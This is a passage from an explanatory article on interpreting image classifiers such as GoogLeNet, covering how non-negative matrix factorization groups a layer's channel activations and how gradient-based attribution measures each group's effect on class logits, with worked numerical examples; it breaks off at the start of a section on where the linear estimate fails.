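# Grouping a vision network's channels by matrix factorization and measuring each group's effect by attribution

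## Channels, activations and the reason for grouping them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". It computes these scores through layers of intermediate numbers, which register features such as edges, fur, a snout or an ear. There are far too many of these numbers for a person to read, so matrix factorization compresses the numbers that one layer produced for an image into a few groups. Attribution then estimates how far each group raised or lowered a chosen score. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), an article in the online journal Distill, combined the two methods.

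### From pixels to class scores

Their network was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), and it won that year's classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its input is a 224-by-224-pixel image with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The network is 22 layers deep, but researchers who study its internals usually refer to nine larger blocks, which they also call layers and label mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b.

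GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position of the image. A channel, or detector, is one such filter. It consists of a set of weights that the network learned in training and that stay fixed afterwards. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers in a small patch of the previous layer by the channel's weights and adds up the products and a constant. It then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the channel's activation at that position.

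For example, a filter might have three weights, 0.5, −1 and 0.4, and no constant. If the previous layer holds 2, 1 and 3, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.2, and the activation is 1.2. If it holds 1, 3 and 1, the sum is 0.5 − 3 + 0.4 = −2.1, and the activation is 0. Every channel replaces negative sums with 0 in this way, so no activation in the layer is negative. This matters for the kind of factorization that Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose.

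The last layer outputs 1,000 numbers called logits, one per category. A higher logit means more evidence for that category. A final function, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Explanations of what counted in favour of a category usually use its logit rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the other categories' logits. For example, if a network had only two categories, with logits of 5 for "Labrador retriever" and 3 for "tiger cat", softmax would give the Labrador a probability of 88%. If the cat's logit were 1 instead, the Labrador's probability would be 98%, even though the evidence for a Labrador was unchanged.

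A gradient connects an activation in the middle of the network with a logit at the end. It is the rate at which the logit changes as that activation rises while the rest of the layer stays the same. If raising an activation from 4.00 to 4.01 moves the Labrador logit from 9.000 to 9.002, the gradient is 0.2. One backward pass gives this rate for every activation in a layer. The rate holds only for small changes, so raising the activation by 4 may not raise the logit by 0.8, because some of the later ReLUs may switch on or off. The 2018 attribution method multiplies activations by gradients, so it has the same limit.

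### The size of one layer

A layer's activations form a block with three dimensions: height, width and channel. In mixed4d, a layer towards the end of the network that Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used for their examples, the block measures 14 by 14 by 528. Each of the 528 detectors runs at 196 positions, which gives 103,488 activations for a single photograph, about two thirds as many numbers as the photograph contains.

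Each position corresponds to a square of roughly 16 by 16 pixels, but the activations there depend on a much larger area of the image around it. A unit is one channel at one position. Researchers often use "neuron" to mean either a unit or a whole channel.

Raw activation values are useless to a reader even when there are few of them. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a blog post announcing the article of the same name, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) say that learning "neuron 538 fired a little bit" doesn't help even an expert. A statement like "The floppy ear detector fired" would be useful, but someone first has to find out what channel 538 responds to.

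### Giving a channel a picture

Feature visualization produces an image that activates a channel strongly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and compute the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to every pixel. They then shift the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat the process for 2,560 steps. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

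Naive optimization fills the image with fine-grained noise that strongly activates the channel but resembles nothing in a photograph. To reduce this noise, the procedure randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that patterns that activate the channel only at one exact alignment are not reinforced. The optimization also runs in an encoding of the image that removes the usual correlations between neighbouring pixels and between colours, which weakens the noise further.

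A pattern appears in an optimized image because it raised the channel's activation. Collecting the photographs that activate the channel most would be simpler, but photographs also contain whatever tends to accompany the thing the channel responds to. The top ten photographs for a channel that responds to grass, for example, might be full of dogs. Optimization also works for a weighted combination of channels, which later makes it possible to draw a picture of a group. Adding a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

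A single image can still mislead. Channel 143 of mixed4a is better described as detecting fur texture, but the plain procedure gave an image with eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes. One of the real photographs that activated the channel showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

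### Channels with more than one meaning

A single channel can respond to several unrelated things. Channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such a channel polysemantic. They argue that it is not detecting some subtle property common to cats and cars, because its visualizations show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate items. According to *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, a gallery of GoogLeNet's channels, such mixtures first appear in layer mixed4d, which also has clean detectors for dog snouts, snake heads and restaurant dishes.

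It is not settled why a network would develop them, but *Zoom In* describes a case that suggests a reason. A channel in mixed4c detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car information is spread over several channels that mostly detect dogs. *Zoom In* calls this superposition and suggests that it saves channels. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still distinguish them by the combination of active channels.

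The phenomenon also occurs outside GoogLeNet. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel in ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. They compared which channels of the preceding layer drove it in each case, and the two profiles had a cosine similarity of only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same mix of inputs. They then split its incoming connections between two new channels, one of which stayed active for clocks and hardly responded to cauliflower, while the other did the reverse. This is fairly good evidence that two detectors shared one output. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) also report neurons with unrelated meanings in DINOv2, a large vision model of a different design.

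A channel's activation can be ambiguous even when its value is exact. An activation of 3.7 on channel 55 might mean whiskers or a radiator grille. The other channels active at the same position may well show which, and this is one reason to look at channels in combination. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) draws an analogy to English, where the 26 letters are a basis for the language but words show far better what it can express.

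### Three ways to cut the block

The block of activations already has natural seams, and the obvious thing is to cut along them. Which seam to choose depends on what one can afford to lose. Suppose that attribution has assigned every unit an effect on the Labrador logit, and consider just two positions and two channels, with invented numbers:

| | Floppy-ear channel | Fur channel | Total for the position |
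|---|---|---|---|
| Position over the dog's ear | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Position over the dog's back | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total for the channel | +2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |

Grouping by position means adding up each row. In mixed4d this gives 196 totals, which can be laid over the photograph as a heat map. The result is like a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels, except that it applies to a hidden layer instead of the input. But a row total doesn't show which detector was responsible, because several things are usually present at one position and the total combines them. In the table, the back appears three times as important as the ear, although the ear detector made the largest single contribution.

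Cutting by channel means adding up each column. The floppy-ear detector's total then includes its effect at every position, and because every channel has a picture, a reader can see what the total refers to. But the total loses location, which matters when a photograph contains both a dog and a cat and a fur detector could have responded to either. Opposite effects also cancel. The fur channel in the table scores zero and looks irrelevant, although it pushed the logit up in one place and down in another. There are also 528 columns, of which a few will matter a good deal and many will matter slightly. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimate that going through that long tail would take a person hours.

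The remaining option is to keep every unit separate, without summing. This preserves all the information, but a useful statement, such as that the floppy-ear detector responded at a particular place and that this favoured "Labrador retriever", is then one of 103,488 statements about the same photograph.

All three cuts also fail to account for the repetition in the block. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. A number of them may well respond together to a photograph of a Labrador, and at neighbouring positions, since an ear can cover more than one square of the grid. A person asking whether the ears mattered would treat these responses as one fact, but the channel cut splits them by detector, the position cut by square, and the unit cut by both.

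### The proposal of March 2018

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues came to the problem from feature visualization. Their work of the previous year showed what individual channels detect but, as Olah and Satyanarayan wrote in their announcement, left open how those channels connect to what the network does in practice. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* tried to show that connection at a scale a person can take in. Because many channels and positions rise and fall together on a given image, and others barely respond, the paper proposed using matrix factorization to choose the groups. The factorization returns a handful of groups, each a combination of positions and channels. A heat map can show where a group is in the photograph, feature visualization provides a picture for it, and each group gets an attribution to each class of interest. In the ideal case, one group covers the dog's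 ears, has an icon that looks like floppy ears, and has a positive attribution to "Labrador retriever".

GoogLeNet is a favourable network for testing this method. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" used it because its channels seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons not yet understood, and described the paper's interfaces as speculative. Success on GoogLeNet is weaker evidence about networks whose channels are harder to interpret, although looking at single channels helps least in those networks and grouping might help most.

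The groups describe only one photograph, because the factorization uses only that image's activations. A different image needs a new set, and a group for floppy ears in the first may have no counterpart in the second. A few groups do not reproduce all 103,488 activations exactly, and the authors acknowledge that any grouping loses information. They claim that factorization has the advantage of letting its user choose what the groups should preserve best, whereas the ready-made ways of dividing the activations discard the same things on every image.

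## Splitting a layer's activations into groups

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) works on a two-dimensional table of numbers, so the three-dimensional block of activations must first be flattened into one. Each of the 196 positions in mixed4d becomes a row, and each of the 528 channels becomes a column. The resulting activation matrix, A, holds the same 103,488 numbers as the block.

Flattening drops the information about which positions were neighbours. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, apply NMF to several other image networks and call the flattened matrix a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows has no effect on the factorization. Nothing in NMF favours compact patches, so if a group covers a compact patch over the dog's ear, it is because the activations there resemble each other. Some of that compactness comes from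 the network, since neighbouring positions depend on largely overlapping areas of the photograph.

### Two small matrices for one large one

The user chooses the number of groups, k. NMF then approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices: S, with 196 rows and k columns, and C, with k rows and 528 columns. Neither may contain a negative number. For position p and channel c, the approximation is

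A(p, c) ≈ S(p, 1) × C(1, c) + S(p, 2) × C(2, c) + … + S(p, k) × C(k, c)

The best pair of matrices minimizes ‖A − SC‖², the sum of the squares of the 103,488 entries in the residual, A − SC. Because the errors are squared, an error of 2 in one activation adds as much to the sum as errors of 1 in four activations. Strongly active channels therefore influence the groups more than weakly active ones, whether or not they matter for the final score.

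A row of C is a channel factor, which lists how much of each of the 528 channels the group contains. A column of S is a spatial factor, which gives the group's strength at each of the 196 positions. The spatial factor becomes a heat map when folded back into a 14-by-14 grid.

Multiplying one column of S by the matching row of C gives one group's share of the activations, a 196 by 528 matrix. The k shares add up to SC. Within one share, every position has the same mixture of channels and only the strength varies. A group therefore can't represent mostly an ear in one place and mostly a snout in another, which would take two groups.

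Doubling a group's spatial factor and halving its channel factor leaves the group's share unchanged, so the scale of each factor is arbitrary. A spatial weight is therefore meaningful only relative to other weights in the same heat map, where a weight of 3 means three times as much of the group as a weight of 1.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came with a notebook of runnable code based on Lucid, a library for visualizing neural networks. The notebook factorizes mixed4d for a photograph of a dog and a cat, with k = 6. S then has 196 × 6 = 1,176 entries and C has 6 × 528 = 3,168. Together they hold 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original 103,488. The notebook turns each spatial factor into a heat map and each channel factor into a feature visualization. It sorts the groups from left to right by where in the photograph each one peaks, so their order doesn't indicate importance. It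 also draws all six heat maps on a common brightness scale without first rescaling the factors. Readers can compare the brightness of two spots within one map, but a difference in brightness between maps may come from the arbitrary division of scale between S and C.

### Finding the numbers

If C were known, finding S would be easy. Each position would be a separate problem of finding the non-negative amounts of the k groups that come closest to that row of A, and every local minimum of that problem is also a global minimum. Finding C would be just as easy if S were known. Both are unknown at the start, so the usual algorithms begin with a guess, improve S while holding C fixed, then improve C while holding S fixed, and repeat. The notebook calls *NMF* from the Python library scikit-learn, which works this way and by default stops after at most 200 rounds.

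Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a particularly simple way to carry out each improvement. It multiplies every entry of S by a ratio:

S ← S × (ACᵀ) ÷ (SCCᵀ)

Here × and ÷ operate entry by entry, and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. The rule for C has the same form, C ← C × (SᵀA) ÷ (SᵀSC). The numerator of each ratio measures how well a group matches the real activations, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current approximation. If the approximation contains too little of the group, the ratio is above 1 and the weight grows. No weight can turn negative, because every number involved is non-negative.

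Suppose four imaginary channels respond to ears, snouts, whiskers and fur, and two groups are fixed at a = (2, 1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 0, 2, 1). One position has activations (4, 2, 2, 3). Both groups start with a weight of 1, so the approximation is a + b = (2, 1, 2, 2). The match between group a and the real activations is 4×2 + 2×1 + 2×0 + 3×1 = 13, and its match with the approximation is 2×2 + 1×1 + 2×0 + 2×1 = 7. The weight of a therefore rises to 13/7, or 1.86. The same calculation for b gives 7/6, or 1.17. This step reduces the squared error from 6 to 0.21. A second step gives weights of 1.96 and 1.06 and reduces the error to 0.02. The exact weights are 2 and 1.

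Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one step to the next. The search can still end above the lowest possible error, at a point where changing S or C alone wouldn't reduce the error. Suppose that an ear channel has an activation of 3 at one position, a fur channel has an activation of 2 at another, everything else is zero, and k = 1. If the initial guess gives the ear's position no weight, the update of C leaves out the ear channel, because the group is absent from the only position where that channel is active. The update of S then gives the ear's position no weight again. The search ends with a group for fur and a squared error of 9, while a group for the ear would have left a squared error of 4.

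A better initial guess avoids that problem. With several groups, however, there can be many local minima, where any small change to S and C makes the fit worse even though a very different pair would fit better. Finding the best factorization is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every matrix. For any fixed k there is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, but practical software uses the alternating search. The implementation by Collins and colleagues took less than a millisecond per image with k = 5 on an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card, so trying several initial guesses adds very little time.

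### One matrix with many exact answers

Even a search that reaches an error of zero may leave the groups undecided. Add two more positions to the example:

| | Ear | Snout | Whisker | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Position 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Position 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The groups a = (2, 1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 0, 2, 1) reproduce this matrix exactly. Position 1 is 2a + b, position 2 is a + 2b, and position 3 is a + b. A person would probably call group a "dog's head" and group b "cat's whiskers", and would conclude that every position contains both in varying amounts.

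But the groups (4, 2, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 4, 3) also reproduce the activations exactly. They are the activations at positions 1 and 2, so position 1 needs weights of (1, 0) and position 2 needs (0, 1). The two groups add up to (6, 3, 6, 6), which is three times the activations at position 3, so position 3 needs a third of each. Both groups now contain all four channels, and a person might call both of them "furry face". The heat maps also change, because each of these mixed groups is absent from one position, while a and b are present at every position.

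Infinitely many other answers lie between these two. Adding up to half of b to group a, and up to half of a to group b, always gives a pair with zero squared error, so the squared error can't be used to choose among them.

(The example is too small to compress anything. The three positions have 12 activations, while two groups need 6 spatial weights and 8 channel weights.)

Now suppose the photograph has two more positions, one containing only a, with activations (2, 1, 0, 1), and one containing only b, with activations (0, 0, 2, 1). These positions remove the ambiguity. For two groups to fit all five rows exactly, each group must be a combination of a and b. The whisker activation is zero at the position with only a. Since nothing can cancel a positive contribution, any group used there must also have zero whisker activation. This rules out every combination that contains b, so one group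 must be a multiple of a. The ear activation is zero at the position with only b, so by the same argument the other group must be a multiple of b. Only the scale of each group and the order in which the algorithm lists them remain free.

Donoho and Stodden (2003) explain this geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* Each position can be represented as an arrow in a space with one axis per channel. The non-negative combinations of the groups fill a cone whose edges are the groups. An exact factorization is a cone with k edges that contains every arrow and never crosses into negative values. In the matrix with three positions, the arrows leave a gap on either side in which the edges can move. The two pure positions lie on the edges and fix them in place.

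Zeros in the data therefore matter a great deal. Donoho and Stodden show that many different cones fit if every number in the data is above some positive threshold and there are as many groups as columns. Activations after a ReLU at least avoid this case, since many of them are exactly zero.

Their uniqueness theorem is about collections of images made up of parts, but its proof uses two properties that can also be defined for a layer. First, every group needs a marker, a channel that is active in that group and no other. Second, for each group, the positions where it is absent must include k − 1 independent mixtures of the other groups, meaning that none of these mixtures is a combination of the rest. If both hold, an exact factorization into k groups is unique apart from scale and order. In the example, the ear is a marker for a and the whisker is a marker for b. Since k − 1 = 1, one position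 without a and one without b are enough.

Donoho and Stodden tried this on 256 synthetic pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. With 16 groups, NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. But the torso was in every picture, which violates the theorem's conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several groups. Something similar could happen in a close-up of a dog where a fur channel is active at every position in the image. The activations don't show which group the fur belongs to, so NMF may spread it over several.

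The conditions are hard to verify on a real photograph. A polysemantic channel is a poor marker because it can belong to several groups. The theorem also assumes an exact fit, but six groups in mixed4d leave a residual. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a factorization that fails them may still be unique. They still help identify which groups deserve more trust, which are those that have both channels and some part of the photograph to themselves.

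### Why the groups tend to look like parts

The ban on negative numbers suits the output of a ReLU, and it also prevents one group from subtracting what another adds to a channel. A group that contains whisker activation therefore adds error when it is used at a position without whiskers. Suppose that only the mixed groups (4, 2, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 4, 3) were available for the pure position (2, 1, 0, 1). The best weights are 0.39 and 0, which leave a squared error of 0.88, mostly because they add whisker activation where there is none. A group that contains only what occurs together avoids this error, so the minimization favours groups with few channels and with heat maps that are zero over much of the image.

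Lee and Seung first made this argument in 1999 about photographs of faces, where NMF produced components that look like mouths, noses and other facial parts. They also applied NMF to the word counts of encyclopedia articles, and "lead" appeared in one component with "copper" and "steel" and in another with "rules" and "law". Similarly, a polysemantic channel such as GoogLeNet's channel 55 can belong to a cat group in one place and a car group in another.

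Still, NMF groups channels whose activations rise and fall together across the image, and a group need not match what a person would call a part. In the example, the ear and snout channels always have activations in a ratio of 2 to 1, so NMF has no basis for separating them. Good results on faces also don't guarantee good results on objects seen from very different angles or in very different poses. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that its groups represent the activations less efficiently than groups without the constraint would, but that in the experience of Olah and colleagues they seem "more independent and semantically meaningful".

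### Principal component analysis and k-means

The efficiency NMF gives up can be measured. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that two older methods minimize the same squared error as NMF and differ only in their constraints on S and C.

Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative numbers but requires the rows of C to be at right angles. No other method can achieve a lower squared error for a given k. On the matrix with three positions, PCA without the usual subtraction of averages gives two components, roughly (0.56, 0.28, 0.55, 0.55) and (0.61, 0.31, −0.72, −0.05). The first is roughly an average animal, and the second contrasts ears with whiskers. The whisker activation of 2 at position 1 is reconstructed as 3.06 from the first component minus 1.06 from the second. Collins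 and colleagues say such cancellations make individual PCA components hard to interpret. PCA can also reconstruct activations as negative numbers, which a layer that ends in a ReLU never produces.

K-means assigns each position to exactly one group, so every row of S contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Lee and Seung describe this kind of rule as "winner-take-all". With two groups, the lowest squared error k-means can reach on the three positions is 2.5, by keeping position 1 as it is and replacing positions 2 and 3 with their average, (2, 1, 3, 2.5). K-means can't represent a position as part dog and part cat, so a mixture either gets its own group or joins the nearest one.

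Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three methods on the penultimate layer of ResNet50, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet categories:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of weights that are zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The reconstruction error is the size of the residual relative to the size of the activations. Instability measures how much the groups' directions change when a method is run on different subsets of 1,000 images, with each group compared to the most similar one from another run. For k-means, the share of weights that are zero is 0.95, which suggests 20 groups, since each row has only one nonzero weight.

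Non-negativity raises NMF's error only 0.03 above the lowest possible value, and NMF's groups are far more consistent from one subset to the next than PCA's. K-means is even more consistent, but its error is clearly larger. The same pattern holds for the two other networks in the comparison. On EfficientNetV2, the errors were 0.60 for PCA, 0.63 for NMF and 0.72 for k-means, with instabilities of 0.41, 0.17 and 0.07. On MobileNetV2, the errors were 0.73, 0.75 and 0.84, with instabilities of 0.43, 0.16 and 0.04.

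PCA's consistency is poor even though it has essentially one answer for a given matrix. That answer can change a lot when the data change a little, probably because components of nearly equal size can rotate into each other with little effect on the error. NMF can return similar groups from similar data, even though a matrix can have infinitely many NMF solutions.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues also measured how far each reconstructed activation vector lay from the nearest real one. On ResNet50 the distance was 0.36 for PCA and 0.29 for both NMF and k-means, which is consistent with the concern about PCA's negative reconstructions. They conclude that NMF is the best compromise, and add that earlier studies with human participants also favoured it.

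These numbers describe thousands of images from a category at once, whereas the notebook factorizes one photograph into six groups, so its error could be higher or lower. Still, the table shows that the error can be large even for the method of choice. A relative error of 0.57 means that the residual holds about a third of the sum of squared activations. The squared error doesn't measure the effect on later layers, so it can't show whether the network would still make the same prediction from the reconstruction.

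### How many groups

No formula gives the right k. The notebook uses six groups for the dog and cat and five for a photograph of flowers, without explaining either choice. The squared error is of limited help, because the best achievable error never increases with k. With 196 groups it reaches zero, since each position can have its own group. Each group adds 196 + 528 = 724 numbers to S and C, so from 143 groups onwards they contain more numbers than A, and the factorization no longer compresses it.

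Collins and colleagues show how the groups change as k grows. They stacked the activation matrices of several photographs of a gymnast and factorized the result, so that all the photographs shared the same groups. The activations came from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, another image classifier. With k = 1, the single group covered most of the gymnast's body. With k = 2, the midsection separated from the limbs. With k = 3, the arms separated from the legs, and with k = 4, the fourth group covered the balance beam. In photographs of elephants, the groups covered the legs, torso, back and head.

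In such cases k sets the level of detail, and several values can be reasonable, since "limbs" is no more correct than "arms" and "legs". But groups don't always split this neatly as k increases. Collins and colleagues warn that a single group may capture the background instead of the object. Going from five components to six in PCA leaves the first five unchanged, but NMF recomputes all its groups, so a group that a reader had already named may change or vanish. A group that persists over a range of k is more credible than one that appears only at k = 6.

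### Where the search starts

The alternating search can reach different solutions depending on its initial values. These can be random, but a different random seed may then lead to different groups. The main alternative is non-negative double singular value decomposition (NNDSVD), which runs the calculation behind PCA, splits each component into its positive and negative parts, and builds the initial S and C from the larger parts. *FACE* (2025), a method that adapts NMF to preserve the network's predictions, uses NNDSVD to make the search faster and more stable.

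NNDSVD sets many entries to exactly zero, and the multiplicative rule can't change a zero. One variant therefore fills the zeros with the average activation. Older versions of scikit-learn used plain NNDSVD by default when k was smaller than the number of channels, and current versions use this variant. The current default solver doesn't use the multiplicative rule and can raise an entry above zero.

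The notebook uses the library's default initial values, so running it twice on the same photograph should give practically the same six groups. This is weak evidence that they are the only good ones. On the matrix with three positions, a fixed starting point would also return the same answer every time, even though infinitely many others fit equally well. Starting from several random seeds and matching the groups across runs is more informative, because it shows which groups recur.

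Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Archetypal SAE*. They mainly studied sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. Many researchers now use them where they might once have used NMF. The team trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and computed the average cosine similarity between matched directions. For one common type of sparse autoencoder, trained on activations of DINOv2, the average was only about 0.5. The classical factorizations in the comparison were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well at the same level of sparsity.

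Fel, Lubana and colleagues take the 0.5 as a rough sign that half the directions reappear in a second run and the rest are new. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees, which would be a different kind of failure. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect. The older methods were more stable in this comparison, but it used large collections of images, and a single photograph with 196 rows gives a factorization much less data.

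### Activations that can be negative

Those classical factorizations did not include ordinary NMF, because it can't be used on most newer networks. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have layers whose outputs can be positive or negative, unlike GoogLeNet's. If an entry of A is −3, the closest a product of non-negative matrices can get to that entry is 0.

One could set the negative entries to zero, but that discards information that later layers may use. Adding a constant to every activation until none is negative removes the zeros that help determine the groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations. It reports that work on neural networks has largely moved to semi-non-negative matrix factorization (semi-NMF).

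Semi-NMF minimizes the same error, ‖A − SC‖², but only S has to be non-negative. Each group is still either absent from a position or present in a positive amount, so its heat map can be read as before, but its channel factor can now raise some channels and lower others. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) factorizes the activations of different networks to compare what they have learned, using NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to language models, where the rows represent pieces of text instead of positions in an image.

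With the looser constraint, two groups can again cancel on a channel, as in PCA, so the argument for parts is much weaker. Uniqueness suffers even more, because, as Donoho and Stodden observe, if only the weights have to be non-negative, any cone that contains the data can be replaced by a wider one, so there are always infinitely many exact answers. Even the matrix with two pure positions becomes ambiguous again. For example, we can replace a by a − 0.1b, which is (2, 1, −0.2, 0.9), and keep b. The pure position (2, 1, 0, 1) is then 1 times the new group plus 0.1 times b, and every other position also has an exact description with non-negative weights.

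Convex-NMF, one of the methods Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested, limits this freedom by requiring each group to be a weighted average of rows of A. This rules out a − 0.1b, because no average of the five rows has a negative whisker activation, and it leaves a and b as the only exact answer up to scale and order. If the two pure positions are missing, the exact answer is still unique, but it consists of the mixed groups (4, 2, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 4, 3), so a stable answer can still combine things that a person would want to keep apart.

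## Measuring how much a group contributes to an output

NMF chooses groups that reproduce a layer's activations without using the logits, so a large group may have little to do with the classification. In an example from Fel, Boutin and colleagues, a photograph shows a St. Bernard, and a group for grass may matter for reproducing the activations even though the network might recognize the dog just as well without it. The method therefore needs attribution as a second step.

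### From a gradient to an attribution

The gradients of the Labrador logit with respect to the activations in mixed4d form a matrix G of the same shape as A. To get a group's attribution, the notebook takes the group's share of the activations (its spatial factor times its channel factor), multiplies every entry by the matching entry of G, and adds up the products:

attribution of group g = Σ S(p, g) × C(g, c) × G(p, c), summed over all positions p and channels c

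If the logit changed at a constant rate, subtracting the group's share from the activations would lower the logit by exactly this amount. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) similarly describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero.

The arbitrary scale of the two factors cancels out in the share, so attributions are comparable between groups, unlike the brightness of heat maps. Since a share has no negative entries, any negative attribution must come from negative gradients.

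The activations are the sum of the k shares and the residual. Multiplying everything by G, entry by entry, and adding up gives

attribution of the layer = attributions of the k groups + attribution of the residual

The last term can be large even when the squared error is small, because NMF doesn't use G. A single activation of 0.2 with a gradient of 5 adds 1.0 to the residual's attribution if no group reproduces it.

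Suppose that at every position in the three-position matrix, the gradient is 0.5 for the ear channel, 0.3 for the snout, −0.4 for the whiskers and 0.1 for fur. One unit of group a = (2, 1, 0, 1) contributes 2×0.5 + 1×0.3 + 1×0.1 = 1.4. The group's strengths at the three positions are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so its attribution is 4×1.4 = 5.6. One unit of group b = (0, 0, 2, 1) contributes −0.7, and its strengths also add up to 4, so its attribution is −2.8. There is no residual, so the two attributions add up to that of the whole layer, 2.8.

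### The dog and the cat

For the photograph of a dog and a cat, the notebook computes the attributions of its six groups to two classes. The groups are in the notebook's left-to-right order. The last column is the difference between the two attributions, computed before rounding.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
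| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |
| Sum | 4.37 | −0.17 | 4.54 |

The difference is often more useful, because the odds that softmax gives one class over another depend only on the difference between their logits. A group's attribution to that difference is its attribution to the first logit minus its attribution to the second. Groups 1 and 2 contribute strongly towards "Labrador retriever" over "tiger cat", and groups 5 and 6 contribute towards the cat. If the linear estimate were accurate for complete removal, removing group 6 would multiply the odds of Labrador over tiger cat by about 18.

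Group 3 lowers the Labrador logit but lowers the cat logit more, so its net effect slightly favours the Labrador. This is easy to miss when reading only one column. Group 4 raises both logits by almost the same amount, so it hardly separates the two classes, although it may well separate both from "teapot". The attributions don't show what any of the six groups responds to.

The sum of 4.37 is only part of the Labrador logit. It leaves out the residual, which the notebook doesn't report, and the constants that the later layers add. It also doesn't measure how confident the network was.

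The gradient contains some noise. GoogLeNet has max pooling steps, which pass on only the largest activation in each small window, so the gradient reaches only that activation. For its heat maps of positions, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* spreads this gradient over the window in proportion to the activations and cancels the checkerboard pattern that otherwise appears. The notebook uses the plain gradient for groups. Summing the results over many positions probably averages out part of the noise, though the article doesn't measure how much.

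### The same activations, a different verdict

The matrix with three positions has other exact factorizations, such as the one with the mixed groups (4, 2, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 4, 3). With the same gradient, one unit of (4, 2, 2, 3) contributes 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. The group's strengths at the three positions are 1, 0 and ⅓, so its attribution is (1 + 0 + ⅓) × 2.1 = 2.8. One unit of (2, 1, 4, 3) contributes 1.0 + 0.3 − 1.6 + 0.3 = 0, so that group's attribution is 0.

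| Factorization | First group | Second group | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5.6 | −2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mixed groups | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Both rows use the same network, photograph and gradient. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the image contains strong evidence against the class, while a reader who saw only the second would find none. Depending on how NMF divides the activations, the second group's contribution can take any value from −2.8 to 0, while the total stays the same.

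Adding the two positions that contain only a or only b makes a and b the only exact answer. Their attributions for the five positions are 7.0 and −3.5. An attribution is no more certain than the group it belongs to, so running NMF from several starting points tests the attributions as well as the heat maps. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, group 6's attribution of −2.12 might shrink or grow in another factorization that fits about equally well.

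### Where the linear estimate goes wrong

Like the gradient, the attribution is reliable only for small changes. Strengthening group 1 by 1% everywhere raises the Labrador logit by about 1% of 3.75, or 0.037. But removing a group is a 100% change, and the three blocks of layers between mixed4d and the final averaging all contain ReLUs, so the attribution may not accurately predict the effect of removal.

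Two toy outputs show how large the error can be. Each depends on two groups with strengths g₁ = g₂ = 2.

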